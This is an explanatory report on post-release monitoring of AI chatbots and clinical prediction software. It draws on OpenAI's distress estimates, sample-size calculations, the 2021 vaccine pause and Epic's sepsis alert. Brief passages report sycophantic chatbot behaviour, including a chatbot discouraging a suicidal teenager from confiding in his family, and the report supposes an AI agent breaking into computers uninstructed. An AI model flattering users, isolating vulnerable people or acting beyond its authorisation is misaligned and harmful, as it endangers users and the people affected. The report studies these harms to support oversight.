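| Signal | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| A single serious event | The person would have come to harm anyway | Nobody connects the event with the chatbot, or the connection emerges months later |
| Rate of flagged conversations | Software flags fiction, research or worry about a friend | Users in distress never mention it, or the harm builds up over many conversations |
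| Expert judgement | Testers dislike a harmless change in tone | Testers never encounter a rare failure |
| User approval | Users prefer a familiar version to a safer one | Users like an answer that harms them |

A single event can be very serious and still be hard to interpret. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. His parents sued OpenAI in August. ChatGPT had sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it had also discouraged him from confiding in his family. Chat logs can make a chatbot's role in one death more plausible than timing alone would, which is enough to justify an urgent review. They can't show how many such deaths there are or whether one version is more dangerous than another. By October 2026 the Wall Street Journal had linked at least seven suicides to long ChatGPT conversations, according to Digital Trends'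 *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. OpenAI had by then retired GPT-4o and faced at least 13 lawsuits over it. Digital Trends cautions that these associations do not establish cause.

Experts can notice problems that nobody thought to measure, as they did with HH, but they also disagree. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether answers in mental health conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time. One expert's verdict would therefore be a poor automatic trigger. A board could get more reliable judgements by asking several clinicians to rate random conversations from both versions without telling them which version produced each answer.

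User approval is the easiest signal to collect, but also the easiest to misread. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5, some users said it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. A board that relied on approval would have counted these complaints against GPT-5, the safer model.

The rate of flagged conversations, compared between randomly assigned groups, is probably the best basis for a written stopping rule because a board can measure it within days. A serious event or strong unease among experts should prompt a review and hold the rollout at its current stage. High approval should not count as evidence of safety.

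### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published figures that could serve as a starting point for such a rule in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. About 0.07 percent of users active in a given week showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. About 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and an estimated 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users fell into more than one category. The technology newsletter Platformer calculated that 0.07 percent came to 560,000 people, since more than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week.

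To make the estimates, OpenAI defined each kind of distress and asked outside mental health experts to review the definitions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its safety team then analysed a statistical sample of conversations. OpenAI did not publish the sample size or its detection system's error rates, but it warned that detecting such rare conversations means accepting some false positives.

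Suppose, for example, that 700 out of a million users are in crisis, and that the software finds 80 percent of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It would flag 560 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly.

The estimates rest on what users typed rather than on clinical examinations, so they are not diagnoses. They also do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's symptoms. *OpenAI uvodi sustav upozorenja za mentalno zdravlje u ChatGPT-u*, an article on the Croatian news site tportal, described the signs of psychosis and mania as connected with the use of AI, but OpenAI had claimed only that they appeared in conversations, and it gave no background rate for comparison.

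Outsiders have little way to check the figures. In *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, Mills Rodrigo (2026) blames much of the public's ignorance on deliberate secrecy by technology companies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted in Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, observed that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. Some mental health professionals told the New York Times that OpenAI might be understating the risk.

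OpenAI warned that the estimates could change materially as its methods and users changed, but news reports were still repeating them in May 2026. Its later publications have mostly addressed other questions. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), published in September, is about the quality of models' answers, including in everyday conversations that earlier tests had neglected. OpenAI's first report on teenage users followed in October, and the figures Geo News gives in *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) cover time spent and breaks taken. By September ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. If the rate for psychosis and mania had stayed at 0.07 percent, that would be at least 700,000 people a week.

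### How many users a test of rare harm needs

Suppose a board wants to know whether a new version raises the rate of possible psychosis or mania from 0.07 to 0.08 percent of weekly users. That sounds trivial, but among 800 million users it would mean 80,000 more people each week. The developer randomly assigns *n* users to each version and compares the two rates after a week. The standard approximation for the number needed in each group is:

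$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here *p*₁ is the old rate, 0.0007, and *p*₂ is the new one, 0.0008. The first *z* value is 1.96, for the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The second is 0.84, which gives the test 80 percent power, an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise. The square of their sum is about 7.85, and the square bracket comes to about 0.0015. Multiplying these two numbers and dividing by 0.0001 squared gives about 1.2 million users in each group.

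The number is so large because very few users contribute a case. With 1.2 million people in each group, the board would expect 840 cases on the old version and 960 on the new one. Chance alone typically changes the difference between two such counts by about 42, so a gap of 120 would stand out, but with a tenth as many users the expected gap would be 12 and the chance variation about 13.

Applying the same formula to groups of other sizes gives the smallest rise that a test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting:

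| Users in each group | Expected cases at 0.07% | Smallest detectable new rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3 or 4 | about 0.3% |
| 50,000 | 35 | 0.125% |
| 500,000 | 350 | 0.086% |
| 1.2 million | 840 | 0.080% |
| 10 million | 7,000 | 0.073% |

A first stage of a few thousand invited users would therefore miss even a doubling of the rate, which takes about 34,000 users in each group to detect. If a board wanted to detect only increases, it could use a one-sided test, which would need about 930,000 users per group instead of 1.2 million. With the error rates in the made-up example above, the software's false flags would hide much of the difference, and each group would need about 3.9 million users. Testing the data repeatedly during a rollout would raise the requirement further.

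In April 2025, two groups of 1.2 million people would together have been less than half a percent of ChatGPT's weekly users. OpenAI had enough users to test HH for a rise of this size, but it was not counting the outcome. Such a test would still have exposed 1.2 million people to HH, but far fewer than the hundreds of millions who could use it after the full release.

The largest developers have so many users, with tens of millions in each group, that a board would detect increases in harm signals too small to justify a halt. The board must therefore decide beforehand how large an increase would justify one.

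Smaller developers have fewer users to test on. Mills Rodrigo cites estimates of 18 to 30 million users for Claude, and the basic test would need 8 to 13 percent of them. For a harm ten times rarer, with the same proportional rise, the two groups together would need about 24 million people, which could be all of Claude's users. A company with 100,000 users could not run the basic test. It could extend the test over many weeks, but that would prolong the exposure, and the extra data would add less than their volume suggests because many of the same people would appear each week.

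At a small company with 100,000 users, the same rise would also harm fewer people, about ten additional people a week. This supports giving small developers a different test but not exempting them, because many small products could together do as much harm as one large one. Companies could pool their data if they agreed on definitions. They could also choose outcomes that every participant can report. Cheng and colleagues needed only 800 people to detect a change in willingness to repair a conflict because each person gave a rating, whereas in a test of psychosis rates more than 99.9 percent of users are counted only as non-cases.

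## The 2021 vaccine pause and monitoring without a control group

OpenAI could have compared HH with the older model in two randomly chosen groups of users before releasing it to everyone. American health officials had no such option in April 2021, when they began to suspect that the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine caused a rare, dangerous kind of blood clot. Nearly seven million people had already received the vaccine, and nobody had assigned them to it at random, so officials had to rely on incoming reports and a rough estimate of how many clots to expect without the vaccine. They paused its use after six cases.

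### The ten-day pause

The FDA authorised the single-dose vaccine, made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Janssen, for emergency use on 27 February 2021. By 12 April, the government had received reports of six recipients who had both a clot in the large veins that drain the brain and a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. People with few platelets do not usually develop clots. All six recipients were women aged 18 to 48, and one had died. European doctors had recently seen similar cases after the AstraZeneca vaccine, which works similarly.

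A group of independent vaccine safety experts reviewed the six cases on 12 April, according to slides published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The next day, the CDC and the FDA recommended a pause. Schuchat and Marks (2021) explained in *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* that doctors needed to learn about the condition because heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could be dangerous for these patients. The statement did not specify how many cases would justify stopping or restarting vaccination. The pause would last until the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a panel of outside experts that advises the CDC, had reviewed the evidence.

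By 23 April the agencies had confirmed 15 cases, three of them fatal, in 7.98 million doses, under a broader definition that also covered clots elsewhere in the body. ACIP voted 10 to 4 that day to resume vaccination for all adults, with a new warning. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) reports that the four dissenters wanted stronger language about the risk to women aged 18 to 49.

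For every million doses given to women under 50, the CDC's model predicted that the vaccine would cause seven clotting cases and, over a month, prevent 297 hospital admissions and six deaths from COVID-19. A fifth of the known clotting patients had died, so seven cases would mean one or two deaths. The benefits for these women still outweighed the risks, but by a small margin. For women of 50 and over, the model predicted one clotting case and 394 deaths prevented.

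The effect of the pause itself is unclear. Tom Shimabukuro, who led the CDC's vaccine safety team, told the committee that his staff would have investigated the cases with or without it, according to ACIP's *Summary Report* (2021). Another CDC official said that the pause had given doctors time to learn about the condition. All the patients known to have received heparin had entered hospital before the CDC's alert. But Oliver, Wallace and colleagues (2022), in *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*, found no fall in the share of patients who died. Of the 39 patients vaccinated before the pause, 5 died, compared with 3 of the 15 vaccinated after it, though these numbers are too small to be conclusive.

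In December 2021 ACIP voted 15 to 0 to recommend the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines over Johnson & Johnson's. The reported rate among women aged 18 to 49 had barely changed, at 8.0 cases per million doses, up from 7.0 in April. But cases had also appeared among men, and the two alternatives were more effective and no longer in short supply. NPR's *FDA limits Johnson & Johnson's COVID vaccine to some people* (2022) reported that the FDA restricted the Johnson & Johnson vaccine further in May 2022, after 60 confirmed cases and nine deaths. The FDA revoked the authorisation in June 2023 at the company's request. By then there was no demand for new supplies, according to the FDA's *Janssen COVID-19 Vaccine*.

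### Comparing observed with expected cases

The six reports came through the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which accepts reports from doctors, patients, manufacturers and anyone else. A report shows only that someone became ill after a vaccination. To judge whether there were too many such illnesses, the CDC estimated how many would have occurred anyway:

$$\text{expected cases} = \text{people exposed} \times \text{annual background rate} \times \text{years of exposure}$$

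*Reports of cerebral venous sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia after Janssen COVID-19 vaccine* (Shimabukuro, 2021) estimates how many cases of these brain clots would be expected at the background rate. About 1.4 million women aged 20 to 50 had received the vaccine. It had been in use for 41 days, so Shimabukuro assumed an average exposure of half that time, or 5.6 percent of a year. Published estimates of the background rate ranged from 0.5 to 2 cases per 100,000 people a year. These figures give 0.39 to 1.58 expected cases, so the six observed cases were 3.8 to 15 times as many as expected.

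The choice of group strongly affected that result. The same calculation for all 6.86 million doses gives between 1.9 and 7.7 expected cases, so six cases would not stand out at the higher background rates. An analyst who picks the group after seeing who fell ill can make a chance cluster look alarming.

The low platelet counts made chance a much less likely explanation. The background rate covered all clots of this type, and a haematologist told ACIP that he had never seen one in a patient with low platelets. Shimabukuro called comparing the cases with that rate "apples and oranges" because nobody had a good background rate for clots with low platelets. If the combination was as rare as doctors thought, the true excess was larger than his figures suggested.

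Recipients of other vaccines provided a second comparison. Americans had received about 182 million doses of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines with no reported cases of the combination, whereas the Johnson & Johnson rate would have produced about 160. Recipients were not randomly assigned to vaccines, so the groups may have differed in age and health, but such differences are unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

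### A sequential test for counts

Repeating this comparison every week increases the chance of a false alarm, just as it does when a trial board repeatedly tests its data. Researchers at the CDC's Vaccine Safety Datalink developed the maximised sequential probability ratio test, which accounts for repeated testing. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* describes the test's use in monthly checks on COVID-19 vaccines.

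Suppose analysts expect *m* cases by a given date and observe *c*. If cases occur independently, the count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of seeing *c* cases when the true average is μ is e^(−μ) μ^*c* / *c*!. The test compares the probability of the observed count under two assumptions. One is that the product has no effect, so μ equals *m*. The other is that μ equals *c*, the value that fits the data best. Dividing the second probability by the first and taking the logarithm gives the log likelihood ratio:

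$$\mathrm{LLR} = c\,\ln\frac{c}{m} - (c - m)$$

Analysts are looking only for increases, so they set the ratio to zero if *c* is no higher than *m*. A ratio above a limit fixed in advance triggers an alarm. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains that analysts calculate this limit from the risk of a false alarm they will accept, the number of looks they plan and the amount of data they expect at each one. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes an older test, by the statistician Abraham Wald, that also requires them to specify the size of the increase they are looking for.

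For example, imagine a board that expects one case a month and plans four monthly looks. With a limit of 2.5, the risk of a false alarm over all four looks is about 3.6 percent. The cases arrive as follows:

| Month | Expected so far (*m*) | Observed so far (*c*) | LLR | Cases needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.39 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.77 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 2.85 | 8 |

In the first two months the board sees twice as many cases as it expected, but such small counts could easily be due to chance. By the end of the third month it has seen 8 cases when it expected 3, so the test statistic, 8 ln(8/3) − 5, reaches 2.85 and triggers the alarm. The board is rather lucky to find out so soon, because if a product doubled the true rate from one case a month to two, this plan would have only about a 40 percent chance of raising an alarm within four months.

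The Datalink runs tests of this kind on health records, but it did not detect the clotting problem. By 17 April, its records covered only about 142,000 Johnson & Johnson doses. At the rate known on 23 April, that many doses would produce about 0.3 cases, and the Datalink had none. The CDC added this type of clot to the list of regularly tested outcomes only after the reports had come in. A sequential test needs a named harm and enough users, but a doctor can report an illness that is not on the list.

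### How the comparison can mislead

Under-reporting lowers the observed count but not the expected one. If the board in the example had heard of only four of its eight cases, the ratio in the third month would have been 0.15. Reports can also arrive late. Officials knew of six cases when they paused the vaccine, but 39 of the 54 patients whom Oliver and colleagues later counted had received it before the pause. Some of those 39 had not yet fallen ill in mid-April, and the later count used the broader definition, so under-reporting explains only part of the difference. The early reports were also misleading about who was at risk. The first 15 confirmed cases were all in women, but 17 of the eventual 54 patients were men.

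Publicity can have the opposite effect. The alert to doctors "supported enhanced case finding", according to CDC slides summarising a safety meeting on 19 April. Between 12 and 21 April, the number of confirmed cases of brain clots with low platelets rose from 6 to 12, although the vaccine was on hold for most of that time. Finding these patients helped their treatment, but when doctors search harder for an illness than they did when researchers measured its background rate, the count can rise without any change in risk.

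The background rate may be wrong or out of date. If the board should have expected 1.5 cases a month, its eight cases would give a ratio of only 1.1, well short of an alarm. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes how the Datalink's developers tested their method on two whooping cough vaccines. The older vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than the newer one, although earlier studies had suggested the opposite. Recorded seizure rates had risen over the years, probably because data collection had improved, and this made the newer vaccine look worse. Analysts may also revise records after using them in a test, and *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that most sequential methods assume they won't.

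Finally, the people who use a product may differ from the people whose data set the background rate. Most local vaccination programmes told the CDC that they had directed the single-dose vaccine to people who might not return for a second dose, such as homeless and homebound people. The general population's background rate may be too low or too high for these groups. Random assignment would deal with this problem.

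### Whether the pause damaged confidence

The pause hurt the Johnson & Johnson vaccine's reputation. In polls cited by MacNeil and colleagues, the share of adults willing to take it fell from 49 percent before the pause to 19 percent by 19 April. Poll results on vaccination in general were mixed. In one poll, 40 percent of respondents said they were more likely to be vaccinated than a month earlier, while in another, about half of unvaccinated respondents said the pause had made them less likely to accept any COVID-19 vaccine.

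*Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome*, based on two large American internet surveys, also found mixed reactions, which depended partly on trust in the health authorities. Hesitancy among unvaccinated people was growing before the pause, kept growing during it and levelled off afterwards. This pattern does not suggest lasting damage, but there was no unaffected group for comparison, so it can't show what would have happened without a pause. Mishra and Dexter (2024), in *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, found gaps in people's understanding of the CDC's message, so some may have been reacting to something officials had not said.

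Better evidence comes from Europe, where some countries paused the AstraZeneca vaccine in March 2021 and others did not. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* compared changes in vaccination between the two groups and found no significant difference in later uptake, of that vaccine or of all vaccines together. The study measures vaccinations rather than poll answers. But people in every country could read about the clots, so it shows the effect of pausing, not the effect of the news.

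The pause probably did little harm to vaccination overall. The evidence that it increased trust is weaker, because a person who felt more willing to be vaccinated in April than in March may have had other reasons. An AI developer should expect a paused product to lose users even if the pause is brief, so the developer has a commercial reason to resist pausing.

### Which AI harms have a background rate

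Observed-versus-expected monitoring would suit some AI harms much better than others:

| Harm | Background rate | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide, or hospital admission for psychosis | Available from death and hospital records | Linking those records to chatbot use |
| Fraud using an AI-generated voice | Partial, from reports to police and banks | Many victims don't report it or can't tell that AI was involved |
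| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | None, because it requires a chatbot | Choosing another chatbot or version for comparison |
| An AI agent breaking into a company's computers uninstructed | Zero without AI agents | Discovering that it happened |

Suicide is hard to monitor, even though its background rate is better measured than most. Suppose that 10 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year and that 100 million people use a chatbot. About 10,000 users would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect. A 5 percent increase would mean 500 more deaths, yet journalists and lawyers might hear of only a dozen cases. Putting 12 observed cases and 10,000 expected ones into the formula would produce no alarm, but this would not show that the chatbot was safe, because the 12 are only the deaths that someone connected with a chatbot, whereas the 10,000 are all suicides among its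 users.

A proper count would require researchers to match users' accounts with death records, which raises serious privacy problems. Distressed people may also be more likely to confide in a chatbot, so its users could have a higher suicide rate even if it did no harm. News of a lawsuit could prompt other families to read old chat logs and report what they find, just as the health alert prompted doctors to look for clots.

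OpenAI has estimated how many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but nobody has an equivalent figure for people who don't use a chatbot. Harms that take years to appear would need a different method.

The vaccine case therefore most closely resembles the last row of the table. The illness was so unusual that a few reports were informative. If an AI agent broke into another company's systems without instructions, investigators could treat that as a harm signal without a sequential test, but they would need the developer's logs and somebody with a duty to report what the logs contained.

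### Reporting systems for AI harms

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue for adverse-event reporting for advanced AI models. They say that testing before release can't reveal every failure, because many depend on how and where people use a model, and that developers know far more about those failures than regulators do. A government reporting system would collect evidence of actual harm without requiring officials to predict it first.

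One proposal would require developers to report a short list of severe events, such as security breaches and safety-critical failures, and let users and other companies report lesser harms voluntarily. A long list would raise costs and could make serious cases harder to find among trivial ones. Companies may also hide failures that expose them to lawsuits, so the proposal would legally protect those that report promptly and honestly, unless they have been wilfully negligent. NASA's aviation reporting system offers comparable protection to people who report near misses. Where possible, reports would go to existing agencies, so the FDA, for instance, would receive reports of medical device failures.

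Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that regulators can't judge the size of a risk from reports unless they also know how widely people use a model and for what. The CDC could calculate a clotting rate within days because it knew how many doses women and men of different ages had received. An AI regulator would need similar figures from developers, such as how many people had used each version and for how long. Someone also has to recognise the event, which may be difficult when a model gives subtly bad advice.

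Stein and Dunlop found only voluntary incident reporting in 2024, and Congress had still passed no reporting law for AI when Gailmard and colleagues wrote. The EU and California now require some reporting. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A separate duty for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, will apply from December 2027 at the earliest. Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The law covers catastrophic harm, loss of control over a model and similar events, so a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would not ordinarily count.

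## Hospital prediction software and systems that keep changing

The Johnson & Johnson vaccine stayed the same, so officials could combine clotting cases from April 2021 with those from December. People who monitor software often can't do this, because the software changes or is used on different people. In April 2020 a University of Michigan hospital switched off a program that warned staff about sepsis. The pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients, and nurses were complaining of too many alerts.

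### Michigan's sepsis alert

In sepsis, a severe reaction to infection damages the organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. The Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018 by the medical records company Epic Systems, gives each patient a risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, report that the pandemic altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which caused a sepsis prediction model to issue spurious alerts. The hospital's AI committee, chaired by a co-author of the letter, then deactivated the model. Unlike a trial monitoring board, this committee could itself switch the model off.

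The evidence that false alerts increased is weaker than the letter suggests. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 percent. The number of daily alerts rose by 43 percent, even though the hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients. But the study did not check how many alerts were correct. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the extra alerts may have been justified.

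A second study found that the alert had performed badly even before the pandemic. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays by Michigan patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 7 percent of those stays. They found that the model raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays but missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis. Only 12 percent of patients with an alert had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

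The team also measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the team found 0.63. The two sides had defined sepsis differently. Epic relied on billing codes and dated the onset from when a doctor acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was imprecise.

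Fosset and colleagues cite the Epic model as an example of performance that declined over time, but the validation study can't show a decline because it measured one period of less than a year. A monitoring board would need to know whether the model had declined, in which case retraining might restore it, or had never worked well at the hospital, in which case it probably needs replacing. A board that began monitoring in early 2020 and used the previous year as its baseline would have treated poor performance as normal.

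The hospital later resumed the alerts and used the original model until it adopted a new version in November 2024. Neither Finlayson and colleagues nor the study of alert volumes mentions a written stopping rule or restart criteria.

### When the patients change

Researchers call the Michigan problem dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. The resulting decline in performance is often called drift. Finlayson and colleagues describe many less dramatic causes. A hospital may buy a different make of scanner or adopt new diagnostic codes. Payment rules may give doctors a reason to record sepsis more often. After a celebrity's diagnosis, people with few or no symptoms may come in for tests.

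In a randomised trial, a shift of this kind affects both groups. If Michigan had randomly assigned some wards to work without the alert, the pandemic would have affected those wards too, and the comparison would still have been fair. A board that has only last year's figures for comparison may mistake a change in the patients for an effect of the software.

Even a fair comparison can go out of date. If an alert helped patients before March 2020 and did nothing for them afterwards, an interim analysis of the whole period would show a modest benefit, which would understate the effect before that date and overstate it afterwards. The board could analyse recent months separately, but it would have fewer cases. A chatbot's users also change, for example when the school year starts. A board would need to know whether a rise in flagged conversations also appeared in the holdout group.

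### When the developer changes the model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and each hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. The new version generated the live alerts while the old one ran silently, so the team could compare both versions' scores for the same patients.

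Pooling the two versions' results would have hidden this difference. But hospitals with the same version number may still be using different products. All four health systems had adjusted the new version to their own patients. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, one would have had to set the alert threshold at 14 and another at 37.

A board must also measure each version the same way. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports two AUCs for the new version, calculated from the same 31,951 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.86 using only each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 using every score. That gap is as large as many differences between versions, so a board that changed its method along with the model could mistake the effect of the new method for a change in the model's performance.

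The validation of the new version appeared in February 2026, about four years after that version's release. The evidence on the original version still had some practical use, because more than 100 healthcare organisations were running the original as late as August 2025.

### When predictions change the outcome

A useful warning leads people to prevent the event it predicts. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) gives the example of another sepsis alert, which led doctors to order antibiotics sooner.

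Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients will go into septic shock without extra treatment. An alert flags 100 patients, including 40 of those 50, so 40 percent of its alerts are correct. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent half of the 40 cases. Anyone who checks the records afterwards will find that only 20 of the flagged patients went into shock. They may conclude that only 20 percent of the alerts were correct, and the alert would look even less accurate if the treatment worked better.

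Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction:

$$\text{true share correct} = P(D \mid A) - \frac{CE(M)}{P(A)}$$

Here *P*(*D* | *A*) is the observed share of flagged patients who went into shock, 0.2, and *P*(*A*) is the share of all patients flagged, 0.1. *CE*(*M*) is the change in the overall rate of shock caused by using the model. In the example the rate falls from 50 to 30 per 1,000, a change of −0.02, and the formula gives the true figure of 0.4.

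In practice, nobody observes the 50 cases that would have occurred without the model. Analysts must estimate the effect of treatment from medical records, assuming they have measured everything that influenced both who received treatment and how patients fared. They can't test that assumption, but the correction still matters. In simulations by Ansari and colleagues, when a model raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points, the observed share correct was off by about 65 percent.

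The error can also make a model look more accurate than it is. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that withholds an artificial lung machine from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 percent. A patient with a predicted chance of 9 percent doesn't get the machine and dies, which seems to confirm the prediction. When developers retrain the model on such deaths, it predicts no chance of survival for similar patients.

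Wong, Currey and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem. Their definition of sepsis required doctors to have ordered antibiotics and laboratory cultures, so an alert that prompted those orders could help create the diagnosis that confirmed it. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version was introduced, which suggests the effect was small.

A board that judges a model by its accuracy could therefore halt a helpful one and keep a harmful one. It can avoid this by comparing how patients fare in randomly chosen groups with and without the model. Ansari and colleagues object that once staff rely on a model, withholding it may put patients at risk. Accuracy could also mislead a board that oversees a chatbot. If a developer shows a crisis line to users whom its software flags as suicidal, and the crisis line helps them, the flags will later look like false alarms.

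### Changes the FDA approves in advance

A manufacturer that makes a significant change to an authorised medical device normally has to apply to the FDA again. Under a predetermined change control plan, it describes future changes in advance. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one, according to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* lists three parts:

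- The description of modifications sets out what the manufacturer may change. It might allow retraining on images from new makes of scanner, for example.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop and test each change, and what results the new version must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

A change outside the plan is subject to the ordinary rules. For instance, if a plan only allowed retraining on adult scans, the manufacturer could not use it to start selling the software for use in children. The manufacturer also could not use the plan to release a version that had failed the agreed tests.

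The FDA finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024, replacing an April 2023 draft, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024). It issued an updated final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. Of 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, 28 had a plan, including 15 in radiology, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Plans may be more common now, because the guidance was not final for most of 2024.

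*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan. The product, Fibresolve, helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers tested it on patients whose data they had not used in training, and checked that it was no worse than the old version for particular groups of patients.

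This procedure guards against an update that makes the software less accurate, but it doesn't show whether patients do better. Evidence from software in use is scarce. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four research databases and found only 18 studies of medical AI after development, few of which monitored a system in live use.

Similarly, the EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", unless the provider defined the change in the original assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law does not specify how detailed that definition must be. A proposed reform of EU medical device law would also add change control plans, but *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that they cover only changes a manufacturer can foresee when it applies.

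That would be a severe limit for a general-purpose chatbot, because its developer may not know what a new model can do until after training. A plan also depends on its tests. OpenAI could have described the April 2025 update in advance as an adjustment to its training rewards, and its tests would still have missed the sycophancy.

### Results that arrive after the next release

A board can test a new version's accuracy on stored data in days, but some harms take months to appear. If the developer replaces the version in the meantime, the results will apply to one that is no longer on sale.

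Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Suppose using these models caused a harm that took six months to appear. Even if the government had not ordered the suspension of Fable 5, its first six-month results would not have been due until 9 December, 99 days after the release of Fable 5.1. Results for Opus 5 would be due on 24 January 2027, four months after the release of Opus 5.5.

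Many users would not fit neatly into either group. Someone who switched to each new model on its release day would have used Fable 5 for 45 days, Opus 5 for 39 and Fable 5.1 for 21. If that person became ill in December, the timing alone could not show which model caused the illness.

A brief exposure might cause harm after a delay, as a dose of radiation can cause cancer. Researchers could still learn about such a harm from Fable 5 by tracking its early users after they switched to another model. The results would come too late to halt its release, but they might help the people affected and warn the developer about similar models. If the harm instead required six months of continuous use, as emotional dependence might, someone who kept switching would never use one model long enough, so only the service as a whole could cause it.

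A board could use an earlier sign as a proxy, as the MASAI investigators did. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests checking a model that predicts 30-day survival against survival at five days. A new harm, though, may have no known reliable proxy.

### Keeping evidence useful across versions

A board could pool the results for versions it judged similar. That would give it more users and a longer record, but it assumes that the versions cause harm at about the same rate. If three versions harm 0.10 percent of their users, a fourth harms 0.20 percent, and each has the same number of users, the pooled rate is 0.125 percent, so a stopping rule set at 0.15 percent would not halt the fourth version. Statisticians can relax the assumption by estimating a separate rate for each version and pulling uncertain estimates towards the average. That works well if the versions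 are alike, but it can hide the one bad version the board is looking for. Similar test scores are also weak evidence that two versions are equally safe, as the sycophantic GPT-4o update showed.

Another option is to monitor the service as a whole instead of each version. Fosset and colleagues recommend something similar for hospitals, which would track deaths, length of stay and other outcomes for as long as they used a prediction tool. They caution that such tracking can't establish cause without a comparison group. For a chatbot, the board could compare users who receive every update with a holdout group that stays on an old version for six months. This would test the developer's whole process of updating its product, but the results would apply to future updates only if those resembled earlier ones. If the results were bad, the board still wouldn't know which version to restore.

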